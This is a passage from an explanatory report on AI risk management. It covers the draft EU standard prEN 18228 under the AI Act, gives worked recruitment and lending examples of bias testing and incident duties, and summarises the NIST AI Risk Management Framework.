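Work on the draft began on 9 April 2024, according to DIN, the German standards body. The public enquiry, in which national standards bodies collect comments and vote, was due to start by 12 February 2025. iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, a sales page that also tracks the draft's progress, gives the enquiry's actual start date as 7 May 2026, almost 15 months late.

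By then CEN and CENELEC had taken emergency measures for the AI Act standards as a group, set out in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and any standard with a positive enquiry result would skip the final vote. The aim was to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. When a standard skips the vote, comments from the enquiry are held over to the next version, so a sound objection to the risk standard might not change the text that providers first use.

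The JTC 21 drafters finished prEN 18228 in December 2025 and submitted it to the Commission before the enquiry. National standards bodies then consulted at different times. Sweden's SIS (2026) accepted comments until 1 July and Finland's SFS (2026) until 9 July. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) announced a German enquiry from 11 September to 11 November, with a translation.

iTeh Standards gives 30 March 2027 as the publication date. That would leave providers of Annex III systems eight months before their duties begin on 2 December 2027, and the presumption of conformity would start only once the Commission had cited the standard.

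This date could slip, though perhaps not by much, judging by the quality management standard, EN 18286. ETUC reports that its draft failed the enquiry vote in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments. Yet by July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet on Luxembourg's official standards portal, listed the standard as published. The data sheet also lists two further reports in preparation, a checklist for AI risk management and a document on fundamental rights impact assessment.

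### Criteria without a level

The draft defines acceptable risk as the level accepted in a given context "based on the current values of society". But it leaves the provider to set the criteria, so a software company has to work out what society accepts and turn that into a rule for its own product.

There is a decent case for this arrangement, because no single figure could suit essay marking, credit scoring and infusion pumps, and device makers have long worked under the same rule. The criteria must also be "objective", and one annex deals with the evidence for them. The draft's definition of objective evidence covers data from observation, measurement or testing, so management's statement that it is comfortable with the risk should not be enough.

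But a device maker can consult clinical data, the record of similar devices and detailed standards for its type of product. AI providers mostly lack these. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) lists compliance questions for providers, including how they define "acceptable residual risk". The draft standard gives them a procedure for arriving at a definition but does not supply one.

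The draft also directs providers to the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which it defines as accepted good practice and not necessarily the latest research. Fraser and Bello y Villarino criticised a nearly identical definition in the Commission's request for standards as vague to the point of being circular. It was unclear whether standards had to follow the state of the art or would determine it. They added that if the term just means industry practice, smaller companies will probably copy the largest ones. They pointed out that Google announced in January 2023 that it would "recalibrate" the risk it was willing to accept, for fear of losing out to OpenAI.

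### When a provider may stop

An acceptability criterion must specify when a provider may stop reducing a risk. Suppose the essay-marking company could buy new training essays for €300,000 a year, which would save 30 of the 50 lost school places. If the company values each place at €5,000, the yearly benefit is €150,000. The candidate tests differ on whether the company must buy the essays.

| Test | The provider may stop when | Must it buy the essays? |
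|---|---|---|
| As far as technically feasible | no further design change would reduce the risk | Yes, even at €3 million |
| As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) | the next measure would cost grossly more than the risk reduction justifies | Probably, as the cost is only twice the benefit |
| Cost-benefit analysis | the next measure would cost more than it gains | No |
| Reasonableness | a careful provider would stop, given the probability, the severity, the cost and any loss of usefulness | It depends on the circumstances |

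The Commission's refusal to let device makers consider cost arose from a dispute over ISO 14971. Fraser and Bello y Villarino write that the standard once treated the EU's phrase "as far as possible" as similar to ALARP. The Commission objected in 2010, and the European edition of 2012 adopted its view. An industry group representing device certification bodies reported that it was now unclear when manufacturers should stop reducing risk.

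Fraser and Bello y Villarino favour reasonableness, whose four factors come from the common law of negligence. One factor, usefulness, prevents absurd results such as a 5 km/h speed limit, which would save lives but defeat the purpose of driving. Usefulness can also count against a system, because the system may remain too dangerous for the good it does even after its provider has done everything possible to reduce the risk.

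They would not give cost and risk equal weight, however, and would resolve doubts in favour of caution, so they suggest ALARP as a compromise. British safety law has used this test since a coal-mining case of 1949. In at least some versions, the cost of a fix must exceed its benefit by a wider margin as the risk grows before a company can refuse it, so a company could refuse an expensive fix for a trivial risk but would have to spend far more than the calculated benefit to reduce a grave one.

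The legislators chose "technically feasible" instead. In *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026), Teichmann nevertheless interprets the final law as a form of ALARP. On this account, the Act bans intolerable risks and leaves broadly acceptable ones alone. High-risk systems fall in between, and their providers must reduce risk until further reduction would be grossly disproportionate. The level of acceptable risk also falls over time. A bias that nobody can yet remove may be tolerable today, but not once a workable remedy becomes part of the state of the art.

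Teichmann even treats "as far as possible", a phrase from Article 15, as synonymous with ALARP, an interpretation the Commission refused to accept for medical devices. The framework would produce sensible decisions, but a provider that relies on it risks authorities interpreting "technically feasible" more strictly. Such a provider would be wise to record why it rejected each feasible measure.

### Rights and injury rates

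ALARP and cost-benefit analysis both need a figure like the €5,000 for a lost school place. Some critics doubt that anyone can estimate such a figure, and others think it would be the wrong thing to use even if someone could.

Grozdanovski and De Cooman observed in *Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights* that the risks in the original proposal are threats to human rights, which are hard to quantify, rather than measurable threats of physical harm. The Commission accepted in its impact assessment that it could not express effects on fundamental rights in money. The draft standard, with good reason, treats any interference with a fundamental right as harm, even if the person suffers no detriment and never finds out. This makes harm even harder to count, and it means that an absence of complaints is weak evidence that no harm has occurred.

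The objection of principle would remain even if measurement were perfect. If a factory cuts its injuries from ten to five a year, most people would call that progress, and they may accept the remaining five because the product is useful. But if a pupil loses a place because of her origin, fair marks for thousands of others don't weaken her claim. Human rights law generally requires an interference with a right to have a legal basis and a legitimate aim, and to go no further than necessary. A low rate of harm doesn't meet those conditions. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes the Act's acceptance of residual risk as "the idiom of product safety, not a bill of rights".

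This objection is strong, but numbers still matter because EU law on indirect discrimination often relies on statistics. A criterion that looks neutral is unlawful if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless its user can justify it objectively. Error rates for language learners would be central evidence in such a case, but a court would not accept a rate as sufficient just because the provider had chosen it in advance.

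### Severity first

Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) reply in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that quantifying risk is compatible with protecting rights. Courts already do some of this quantification. One EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully transferred to a third country, and judges assess how serious an interference with a right is when they decide whether it is proportionate. Where a monetary value is unsuitable, assessors can rank interferences from mild to grave.

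Gasiola and colleagues reject the simplest way of combining probability and severity, which is to multiply them and add up the results:

Expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

Here P(E) is the probability of a harmful event E, s(E) is its severity, and the sum covers all such events. The total can hide rare but grave harms. Suppose a lost school place has a severity of 100 and a late exam result a severity of 1. A 0.01% chance of losing a place then scores 0.01, while a 5% chance of a late result scores 0.05, so the company would fix the delays first.

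They think the Act implies a "severity-first" approach, in which the assessor considers how severe an interference would be before considering how likely it is. The Act prohibits some practices because of their severity alone, and no purpose can outweigh an interference that reaches the core of a right. Their argument is mostly about how the Act sorts systems into risk classes, but it also applies quite naturally to residual risk. The essay-marking company would first decide which harms it must rule out, then rank the others by severity, and only then estimate how often they occur.

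Gasiola and colleagues are much less optimistic about letting companies choose the method, because of what they call "risk hacking". The essay-marking company could truthfully report a 0.5% probability of harm per essay. It could equally report that the program will almost certainly harm somebody this year, since it marks 10,000 essays. A company that collects hardly any data might observe no harm and estimate the probability at zero. Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations. If they are right, a standard that lets providers set their own criteria should at least prescribe how to calculate the probability of harm.

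### What the draft does about rights

The definitions suggest that the drafters took the objection seriously. They distinguish absolute rights, which nobody may limit under any circumstances, from qualified rights, where the law permits interference under certain conditions. A note states that severity need not be a number. Annex C covers how legal protection varies between rights, and one of its headings is "Establishing risk acceptability criteria for fundamental rights interferences".

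These definitions point to a two-stage judgement. For a qualified right such as privacy, the provider would first establish whether the law allows the interference, and only then apply a criterion to the remaining risk. For an absolute right such as freedom from torture, no interference would be acceptable. This largely answers the objection of principle, because the provider would calculate risk only where the law allows some interference.

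A criterion of zero is hard to test, however. If a system passes all of 3,000 independent tests, the provider can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000. If only zero is acceptable, the provider has to rely on design, for instance by leaving out the function that could cause the interference.

The draft's answer also has two weak points. First, Annex C is "informative", which in a standard means that it contains no requirements, so a provider could claim to follow prEN 18228 while ignoring the annex. Second, the draft defines a category of "privately enforceable" rights, which private persons and organisations have an enhanced legal responsibility to protect. A company might take this as permission to disregard rights that bind only the state. Article 9 makes no such distinction, and the buyer of an essay-marking program may well be a state school, which those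 rights would bind.

### Who should set the level

Harmonised standards have supported EU product safety law for decades, but Gornet and Maxwell (2024) note in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* that such standards had never before been used to show compliance with fundamental rights. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, found that neither the Act nor its standards were likely to resolve the legal and political questions behind the requirements. Most experts in its study also saw prohibitive barriers to meaningful participation by civil society.

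CEN and CENELEC respond that JTC 21 has attracted the widest participation in European AI standardisation so far, including small firms and non-governmental organisations. CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act* says the trade union confederation has been active in developing the risk management standard. The draft's definitions mention "proxies", such as advocacy groups that represent affected people, and a note calls consultation "useful" for defining acceptability criteria. A note in a definition doesn't oblige anyone to consult, though the clauses behind the paywall may.

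Wide participation in the committee has only a limited effect on which risks are accepted. A trade union can influence how providers must set their criteria, but the standard fixes no levels, so the union has no say in how many unfair rejections a particular vendor accepts. To give it one, the vendor would have to consult the union separately, or a public authority would have to set limits.

In the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, the legal scholar Karen Yeung and her co-author Shaw favour the second route. They argue that well-resourced companies can shape standards in their own interests, and that the Commission should take charge of politically contested digital subjects through "common specifications". The Commission adopts these rules itself, and they carry the same presumption of conformity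 as a harmonised standard. Article 41 of the Act allows them under certain conditions, including where a standard does not sufficiently address fundamental rights.

The Commission could set minimum criteria for a few common uses, such as ranking job applicants or marking exams, though it is no better placed than the standards bodies to choose one level of acceptable risk for every high-risk system. It could also prescribe how providers must count errors. Providers could still exceed the minimum, but they could not choose whichever way of counting suited them.

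## A recruitment system taken through the cycle, before and after release

This section follows an invented vendor whose program reads CVs and rejects applicants who seem unqualified, so that recruiters can spend their time on the others. The vendor intends the program for office jobs and will release it in February 2028, after the duties for Annex III systems begin. All figures about the vendor and the program are illustrative.

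Each year 10,000 qualified people apply to the vendor's customers through the program, and 1,000 of them have a career gap. In a trial, the first version wrongly rejects 12% of the qualified applicants with a gap and 4% of those without. At those rates, it would wrongly reject 120 people with a gap and 360 without one each year.

### Finding the hazard

The program marked down mothers, though nobody designed it to. It was trained on past decisions by recruiters who preferred unbroken careers, and a career gap can be a proxy for sex or parenthood because women take most of the long breaks to raise children.

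A test that only compared women with men would probably miss this. Suppose half of the 10,000 applicants are women, and 800 of the 1,000 people with gaps are women. The program then wrongly rejects 264 of the 5,000 women (5.3%) and 216 of the 5,000 men (4.3%). The one-point difference looks harmless because the rate for women averages the 800 who have a gap with the 4,200 who don't. The vendor has to identify career gaps as a hazard before it can choose a metric that detects the problem.

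Research on hiring tools gives vendors good reason to test for bias. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three language models that can match CVs to job descriptions. They added names associated with Black or white men and women to more than 500 publicly available CVs and compared these with more than 500 job descriptions in nine occupations. The models significantly favoured white-associated names in 85% of the tests and female-associated names in 11%. These percentages measure how often a preference appeared, not how large it was, and the study varied names rather than career gaps. The vendor therefore has to measure its own error rates rather than take them from published research.

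The provider needs sensitive data for some of this work. EU privacy law counts health data, but not sex or parenthood, among its "special categories" of personal data, and some people have career gaps because they were ill. Article 4a, which the Omnibus added to the Act, lets a provider use special categories to detect and correct bias if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate. The provider must not give other parties access to the special-category data and must delete the data once it has corrected the bias.

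The Omnibus also extended this permission to deployers of high-risk systems. But an employer that finds a bias against people who have been ill can't send the vendor the records that prove it. It could presumably send totals that can't be used to identify any applicant.

### Reducing the risk

Before testing further versions, the vendor records two acceptability criteria for this hazard. The upper 95% confidence bound on the rate of wrong rejections must be below 8% in each group, and the measured rates must differ by less than 2 percentage points.

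The vendor then removes employment dates from the program's input and retrains the program on total years of experience. This helps people with gaps in employment, but not enough, so the vendor next has a recruiter at the employer review every rejection before it goes out.

| Version | Wrong rejections, career gap | Wrong rejections, no gap | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12% (120 people a year) | 4% (360) | 8 points | Fails |
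| Redesign | 7% (70) | 4.5% (405) | 2.5 points | Fails |
| Redesign with human review | 5.5% (55) | 4% (360) | 1.5 points | Passes |

The redesign reduces the total number of wrong rejections only from 480 to 475. It prevents 50 wrong rejections among people with gaps but adds 45 among people without them, because employment dates also contained useful information. A vendor that looked only at overall accuracy would see almost no benefit. Whether this trade is fair is the kind of question raised by the "appropriate balance" requirement in Article 9(4), and the vendor should record its answer. Human review then reverses 15 wrong rejections of people with gaps and 45 of people without, so neither group has more wrong rejections than under the original version.

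Article 9 requires the vendor to make design changes, as far as they are technically feasible, before turning to human review. The vendor's file should therefore also explain why it stopped at 7%, for example by listing the other designs it tried and their results.

The remaining 415 wrong rejections a year, counting both groups, are the residual risk from this hazard. The vendor still has to judge the other hazards, such as misreading foreign qualifications, and then the program as a whole. The program might pass one test on applicants with a gap and another on applicants with foreign degrees, while applicants with both face a much higher risk than either test shows.

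### How many people to test

A measured rate of 5.5% passes only if the vendor has tested enough people. A common approximation for the upper 95% bound is:

Upper bound = p + 1.645 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the measured rate and n is the number of qualified applicants from the group in the test. With 1,000 people, the bound is 0.055 + 1.645 × 0.0072, or about 6.7%, which passes. With 100 people, it is 0.055 + 1.645 × 0.0228, or about 9.3%, which fails. About 225 people would be just enough to pass.

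A test on 100 people would produce five or six errors rather than five and a half. Either result would fail, with bounds of 8.6% and 9.9% respectively. The approximation is also too lenient for small samples. An exact calculation for five errors in 100 gives a bound of about 10%.

The redesign without human review fails the criterion for the difference at any sample size. In a test of 1,000 people with gaps, it would also fail the 8% criterion, because a measured rate of 7% has an upper bound of 8.3%.

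However, the criterion for the difference ignores the uncertainty in the measured rates. If the vendor tests 1,000 people in each group and measures a difference of 1.5 points, the upper 95% bound on the true difference is about 3 points. To show with the same confidence that the difference is below 2 points, the vendor would need to test roughly 9,800 people in each group, but each year its customers see only 1,000 qualified applicants with gaps. Because the Act prescribes no level of confidence, the vendor could reasonably keep its criterion, but it should record that the test can't rule out a difference of more than 2 points, and use data from after release to estimate the difference more precisely.

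The test also depends on who decides that an applicant is qualified. If the recruiters who label the test CVs distrust career gaps, they will label some good applicants unqualified, and the program's rejections of those people will not count as errors. The vendor can reduce this bias by hiding the dates from the recruiters and having two of them label each CV. The vendor should also test each version on new CVs, since a vendor that keeps adjusting a program against the same 1,000 people will eventually pass by fitting the program to them.

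### Whether reviewers correct the program

The pass depends on recruiters disagreeing with the software when it is wrong, and there is evidence that many don't. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people choose candidates for 16 occupations with simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with recommendations that favoured no race, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one race, participants favoured it too in up to 90% of cases.

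That experiment concerned race and used simulated recommendations, so the 90% doesn't carry over to career gaps, but the experiment is still a strong reason to test the reviewers and the program together. The vendor should measure the 5.5% with recruiters who have a normal workload and don't know which rejections are wrong. A test with its own specialists, who know what to look for, would give too favorable a result.

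The reviewers' workload matters because they see unqualified applicants too. If the program rejects 30,000 applications a year and a proper review takes two minutes, the customers' recruiters will spend 1,000 hours a year on reviews. A customer that bought the program to save those hours will be tempted to approve rejections in bulk. Its error rates would then return to 7% and 4.5%, which the vendor has already judged unacceptable.

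The instructions must therefore make the review a condition of use. The vendor can also show reviewers the CV before the program's verdict, and occasionally insert a test CV from a clearly qualified applicant to check whether reviewers catch a wrong verdict.

### Logs and the monitoring plan

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically over its lifetime. The logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, and must support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. The Act lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, so the vendor has to decide what to log. Useful entries for this program would be the version, the type of job, the score, whether a reviewer opened the application, for how long, and whether the reviewer changed the outcome. Buscemi and colleagues want such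 records to be tamper-evident.

Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Six months is short for this program, because it takes a year to collect 1,000 qualified applicants with gaps. The vendor might ask customers to keep logs longer where data protection law allows it, or to calculate the totals before deleting the logs.

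The vendor can't work out the rate of wrong rejections from logs alone, because logs record who was rejected but not who was qualified. Someone has to reread applications, so the vendor needs a plan for getting this information. Article 72 requires a plan anyway, and waiting for complaints would not satisfy it. According to the European Commission's *Article 72* page, the provider must "actively and systematically" collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, in proportion to its risks. The data must allow the provider to evaluate whether the system still complies.

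A sensible plan would combine three sources of information. Each quarter, recruiters who can't see the program's verdicts would reread a sample of applications. The vendor would also compare incoming CVs with those in its tests to check for drift. This can reveal problems early because nobody has to decide who was qualified. Customers would pass on complaints and the results of discrimination claims. The plan should also set in advance the rates that would lead the vendor to investigate or stop the program.

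Most of this information comes from customers. Under Article 72, deployers "may" supply data but don't have to, and Article 26 requires them to inform the provider only "where relevant". The vendor would therefore benefit from requiring the quarterly samples in its sales contracts.

The Act originally required the Commission to set a binding template for the plan. The Omnibus replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. Providers have more freedom as a result, but if the Commission publishes on that date, they will have only three months between the guidance and the start of their duties.

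The Omnibus postponed Articles 9, 12 and 26 of the Act, but not Article 72 or the incident rules in Article 73, which have formally applied since 2 August 2026. These probably have no practical effect on recruitment tools yet, because the rules that class a system as high-risk were also postponed, and Article 111(2) exempts systems released before the new date unless their design changes significantly.

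### A new kind of job

Two months after release, a logistics company that bought the program for its head office starts using it to hire warehouse staff. The drift check raises an alarm because 30% of the new CVs contain gaps, compared with 10% before. Recruiters then reread the warehouse applications and find 200 qualified people with gaps. The program and its reviewers had rejected 18 of them, or 9%.

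At the expected rate of 5.5%, there would have been 11 wrong rejections. Chance alone would produce 18 or more only about 3% of the time, so the vendor should treat the increase as real. The vendor can't tell from the rate alone what went wrong. Reviewers may have stopped reviewing, which would raise the expected rate to about 7% and the probability of 18 or more wrong rejections to about one in six. The program may also be worse at judging applications for warehouse work. Warehouse workers often have breaks between temporary contracts, and the program may read their short jobs as a lack of experience. The vendor can check the logs to see whether reviewers opened the applications, which would help separate these explanations.

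What the law requires of the company depends partly on the instructions. Article 26, in the amended text reproduced by Osborne Clarke, obliges deployers to:

- use the system according to its instructions
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- make sure that input data under their control are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose
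- monitor the system and inform the provider where relevant
- tell people that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them.

If the instructions limit the program to office jobs, the company has broken the first of these duties and has to stop using it in the warehouse. If they mention no job types, warehouse hiring is arguably part of the intended purpose, and the vendor should have tested the program for it. Even with a clear limit, the vendor could easily have foreseen that an employer with one licence would use the program for all its vacancies, so the risk analysis should have covered this as misuse. The vendor could have made the program reject job descriptions unlike those in its tests.

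When a deployer has reason to think that use according to the instructions may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend that use and inform the provider and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. This wording doesn't cover use against the instructions. The deployer must still suspend such use because it has a duty to follow the instructions, but it isn't clear that it must also notify the authority.

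The vendor has its own duties under Article 20. If it has reason to think the program doesn't conform to the Act, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and inform its deployers. If the program presents a risk, the vendor must also investigate the causes with the deployer that reported it and inform the authorities. The vendor could block warehouse vacancies for every customer the same day, then look for other customers who have used the program this way.

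The vendor also feeds the new evidence back into its risk analysis under Article 9(2)(c). It adds breaks between temporary contracts as a hazard and decides whether to support warehouse jobs or exclude them permanently. None of these articles expressly requires anyone to reconsider the 18 applicants. They can ask the company for an explanation under Article 86, and equality law may entitle them to compensation, but they would first have to suspect that something went wrong.

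### Whether this is a serious incident

The vendor may also have to file a report under Article 73, which covers serious incidents. The European Commission (2025) quotes the definition in its draft guidance: an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights. Only the last of these is likely to apply to a recruitment tool.

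A rate of 9% breaches the vendor's own criterion but doesn't show whether anyone's rights have been infringed. If the 200 applicants with gaps are mostly women, the program has put women at a disadvantage by mistake, and the company would struggle to justify that. If they are mostly men between seasonal contracts, the case for sex discrimination is weak, and there may be nothing to report. The vendor has to correct the fault in either case. But it needs to know who the rejected applicants are before it can decide whether to file a report, and the company may not have collected that information.

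If it is a serious incident, the vendor must report it to the market surveillance authority of the country where it occurred, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* page sets out. The deadlines are:

| Incident | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Most serious incidents, including a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days after becoming aware |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |

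These are outer limits, and the vendor must report as soon as it has established a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the program and the incident. If it learns of the warehouse results on 3 April 2028, it must report by 18 April. It may send an incomplete report first and finish it later, which is safer when the statistics are still uncertain.

A recruitment vendor might not expect the two-day limit, which applies to a "widespread infringement", roughly one that harms people's collective interests across several member states. If the vendor finds the same fault at warehouse employers in Belgium, Poland and Spain, it may have two days to report it instead of fifteen.

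When the deployer identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider and then the authorities. If it can't reach the provider, it must take over the reporting.

After reporting, the vendor must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the program in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The vendor can satisfy both this rule and the duty to correct faults immediately by preserving a copy of the faulty version with its logs and switching the program off for warehouse vacancies. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the notification, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 73*.

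The Omnibus did not change Article 73, but a new rule in Article 75 sends some reports to the AI Office, the Commission's AI supervisor. This applies if the same company or group developed both the screening program and the general-purpose model behind it, or if the program is part of a very large online platform. A vendor that licenses its model from an unrelated developer would normally report to a national authority. Under the amended Article 77, equality bodies can obtain the vendor's documentation through the market surveillance authority when they need it for their work, so a specialist in discrimination may read the risk file.

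Official guidance on reporting serious incidents is still incomplete. The European Commission opened a consultation on its draft on 26 September 2025, after the legal deadline had passed in August (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), updated after the Omnibus, found no final version. It also found that several member states had yet to appoint authorities, so in some countries a vendor would not currently know where to send the report.

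### When a repair becomes a substantial modification

Suppose the vendor retrains the program on warehouse CVs to support warehouse jobs. If this counts as a substantial modification, the new version needs its own conformity assessment before release. Under Article 3(23), it counts if the vendor did not plan the change in its first assessment and the change affects compliance or the intended purpose.

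The Omnibus left this definition alone. Guidelines on it are still in preparation, as CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes; CERRE is a Brussels think tank on regulation. Until they appear, the text suggests these answers:

| Change | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| The vendor fixes a display fault that has no effect on scores or reviews | No |
| The vendor adjusts the rejection score within limits it tested and documented before release | No, because it planned the change |
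| The vendor replaces the underlying language model without having planned to | Probably, because accuracy and bias may change |
| The vendor retrains an office-only program for warehouse jobs | Yes, because the intended purpose changes |
| The employer uses the unchanged program for warehouse jobs | Probably not, because nobody has changed the program |
| The employer retrains the program on its own warehouse staff | Probably, and the employer becomes the provider |

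If the employer uses the unchanged program for the wrong jobs, this fits better under misuse and the deployer's duty to follow instructions than under modification of the intended purpose, though the point is debatable. The Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider specifies, and its definition of substantial modification begins with a change to the system.

If the employer becomes the provider by retraining the program, it must meet all the requirements of Article 9 for its version. Article 25 then requires the original vendor to assist the employer. The exception to this duty, for products that must not be changed into high-risk systems, makes little sense for a program that was high-risk from the start.

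The words "compliance is affected" are the hardest to apply. Read literally, they include improvements, so a vendor that repairs a bias would need a new assessment while one that ignores it would not. A more practical reading would require a new assessment only when the change makes the earlier evidence unreliable. The best solution builds on the European Commission's advice that providers anticipate a system's evolution in their risk management. Before release, the vendor can describe the kinds of retraining it expects, the tests each new version must pass and the limits within which the results must stay. A repair within those limits would then be a planned change.

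A recruitment vendor can carry out a new assessment itself, mostly by repeating the tests and updating the file. The incentive to leave a fault alone is stronger for a program released before December 2027, because a redesign that removed a bias against career gaps could end the program's exemption and make all the duties of Article 9 apply.

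## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

The voluntary AI RMF is the nearest US counterpart to Article 9. Congress directed NIST to develop it through the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. NIST is an agency of the Department of Commerce that develops measurements and standards but does not regulate companies. According to NIST (2021), the agency requested information from the public in July 2021, published a concept paper that December and released two drafts in 2022. It released version 1.0 in January 2023.

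Suppose a US bank buys a program that approves or declines small personal loans. Each year 10,000 people who would repay a loan apply for one, and the program wrongly declines 300 of them (3%). These figures and the later ones about the bank are invented.

### Risk and harm

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how large its consequences would be. As in ISO 31000, the consequences can be good or bad, so the framework also covers ways to increase the benefits of AI. For harmful events, the definition is close to the AI Act's.

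The framework sorts harms into three kinds. Harm to people includes the loss of rights, safety or economic opportunity, discrimination against a group, and damage to democratic participation. Harm to an organisation includes lost money, security breaches and a damaged reputation. Harm to an ecosystem includes damage to the natural environment or to an interconnected system such as global finance or a supply chain.

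The 300 wrong refusals hurt the applicants much more than the bank. If each applicant borrows elsewhere and pays $400 more, together they lose $120,000 a year, while the bank loses $15,000 if it would have earned $50 on each loan.

The AI RMF covers both losses, but it also advises organisations to manage AI risks as part of their general enterprise risk management, where the larger loss can easily go unrecorded. In October, NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) introduced a draft enterprise risk guide that has organisations express technology risks in "financial, mission, and reputational terms". The bank's risk register would then show $15,000, plus any damage to its reputation if the applicants found out, and the bank would need a separate entry for what the applicants lose.

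### Seven characteristics of trustworthy AI

NIST describes trustworthy AI by seven characteristics:

| Characteristic | What it means | Example for the loan program |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | The system does what its intended use requires, and keeps doing it | It predicts repayment by this bank's customers as well as by the people in its training data |
| Safe | It does not endanger life, health, property or the environment | Seldom a concern in lending |
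| Secure and resilient | It withstands attacks and unexpected events, or fails gracefully | Loan officers can take over if someone tampers with it |
| Accountable and transparent | People can get information about the system and its outputs, and somebody answers for them | A declined applicant learns that a program was involved and whom to contact |
| Explainable and interpretable | People can find out how it works and what an output means | A loan officer can tell an applicant why the program declined her |
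| Privacy-enhanced | It protects people's autonomy, identity and dignity | It does not infer an illness from card payments |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Its developers and users deal with discrimination and other harmful bias | Creditworthy applicants from different groups face similar refusal rates |

Validity and reliability come first, because a program that can't predict repayment isn't trustworthy, however good its explanations are. The characteristics can also conflict. A more accurate model may be harder to interpret, and protecting privacy may reduce accuracy when data are scarce. Measurement can show how large such a trade-off is, but NIST leaves the choice to the organisation, which should make it openly and be able to justify it.

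NIST also warns that reducing bias does not necessarily make a system fair. The bank might refuse applicants from every ethnic group at the same rate and still exclude blind people with an application form they can't use.

A standard of comparison for these characteristics is hard to find. If the bank's loan officers wrongly decline 4% of creditworthy applicants and the program wrongly declines 3%, the program looks better. But a loan officer can phone an applicant about a missing payslip, while the program may just decline her. NIST lists this lack of a simple human baseline among the challenges of measuring AI risk, along with metrics that people can game and laboratory results that don't hold up in real use.

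### Govern and Map

The core of the framework has four functions, Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, which contain 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Each subcategory describes an outcome, and the organisation decides how to achieve it. NIST expects most users to set up Govern first, then continue with Map, followed by Measure or Manage. It stresses that the subcategories are not a checklist and that organisations may choose only some of them.

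Govern covers the organisation as a whole. GOVERN 1.6 calls for a way to inventory the organisation's AI systems. The bank would produce a register with the version, vendor and responsible manager of each system, including the chatbot that its marketing department bought without reporting it. GOVERN 2.3 makes executives responsible for decisions about AI risk, so a named executive would sign the approval of the loan program. GOVERN 6.2 covers failures in high-risk data or AI systems from other companies, so the bank would write and rehearse a plan for its loan officers to take over if the vendor's service stopped working.

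Map establishes what a particular system is for and whom it could affect. For MAP 1.1, the bank would describe the program's purpose, users, setting and assumptions, for instance that it handles loans of up to $5,000 for existing customers. For MAP 1.5, it would record its risk tolerance, perhaps that the program may decline at most 5% of creditworthy applicants. For MAP 5.1, it would estimate the likelihood and magnitude of each impact, based on evidence such as past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and feedback from outsiders. It could record these estimates in a table, with one row for wrong refusals and another for loans that customers can't afford.

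After mapping the risks, the organisation makes an initial decision about whether to go ahead. Under MANAGE 2.1, it should also consider workable alternatives without AI. The bank might find that a simple one-page scoring rule does nearly as well as the program and is much easier to check.

### Measure and Manage

Under MEASURE 1.1, an organisation chooses metrics for its most significant risks first and records what it can't or won't measure. The bank would record that it never finds out whether the people it turned down would have repaid. It could estimate how many would have by lending to a random sample of them. Suppose the program declines 2,000 applicants a year, and the bank lends to 200 of them. If 30 repay, or 15%, the bank can estimate that the program wrongly declines about 300 people a year. With such a small sample, the true number could be from roughly 200 to 400.

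MEASURE 1.3 calls for assessment by internal experts who were not the system's front-line developers, by independent assessors, or by both. For the bank, this could mean a report by a risk team that had no part in choosing the vendor. MEASURE 2.11 requires an evaluation of fairness and bias, which would give the bank a table of wrong refusals by group.

The Manage function covers acting on the results. MANAGE 1.3 lists four possible responses to a high-priority risk: mitigating, transferring, avoiding or accepting it. The bank could have a loan officer review refusals near the cut-off, make the vendor pay for discrimination claims, stop using the program for customers with short credit histories, or accept the errors. MANAGE 2.4 covers switching off systems that behave inconsistently with their intended use. For this, the bank would name the people who may stop the program and test that they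 can.

MANAGE 1.4 calls for documenting the residual risks to "downstream acquirers" of an AI system and to its end users. In the framework's vocabulary, the bank is an acquirer and its loan officers are end users, but a declined applicant is an "affected individual". Read literally, MANAGE 1.4 leaves out the people with the most to lose. NIST probably didn't intend this, since it recognises in the introductory chapter that residual risk affects these people too. The bank should document the risk to them as well.

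### The Playbook and profiles

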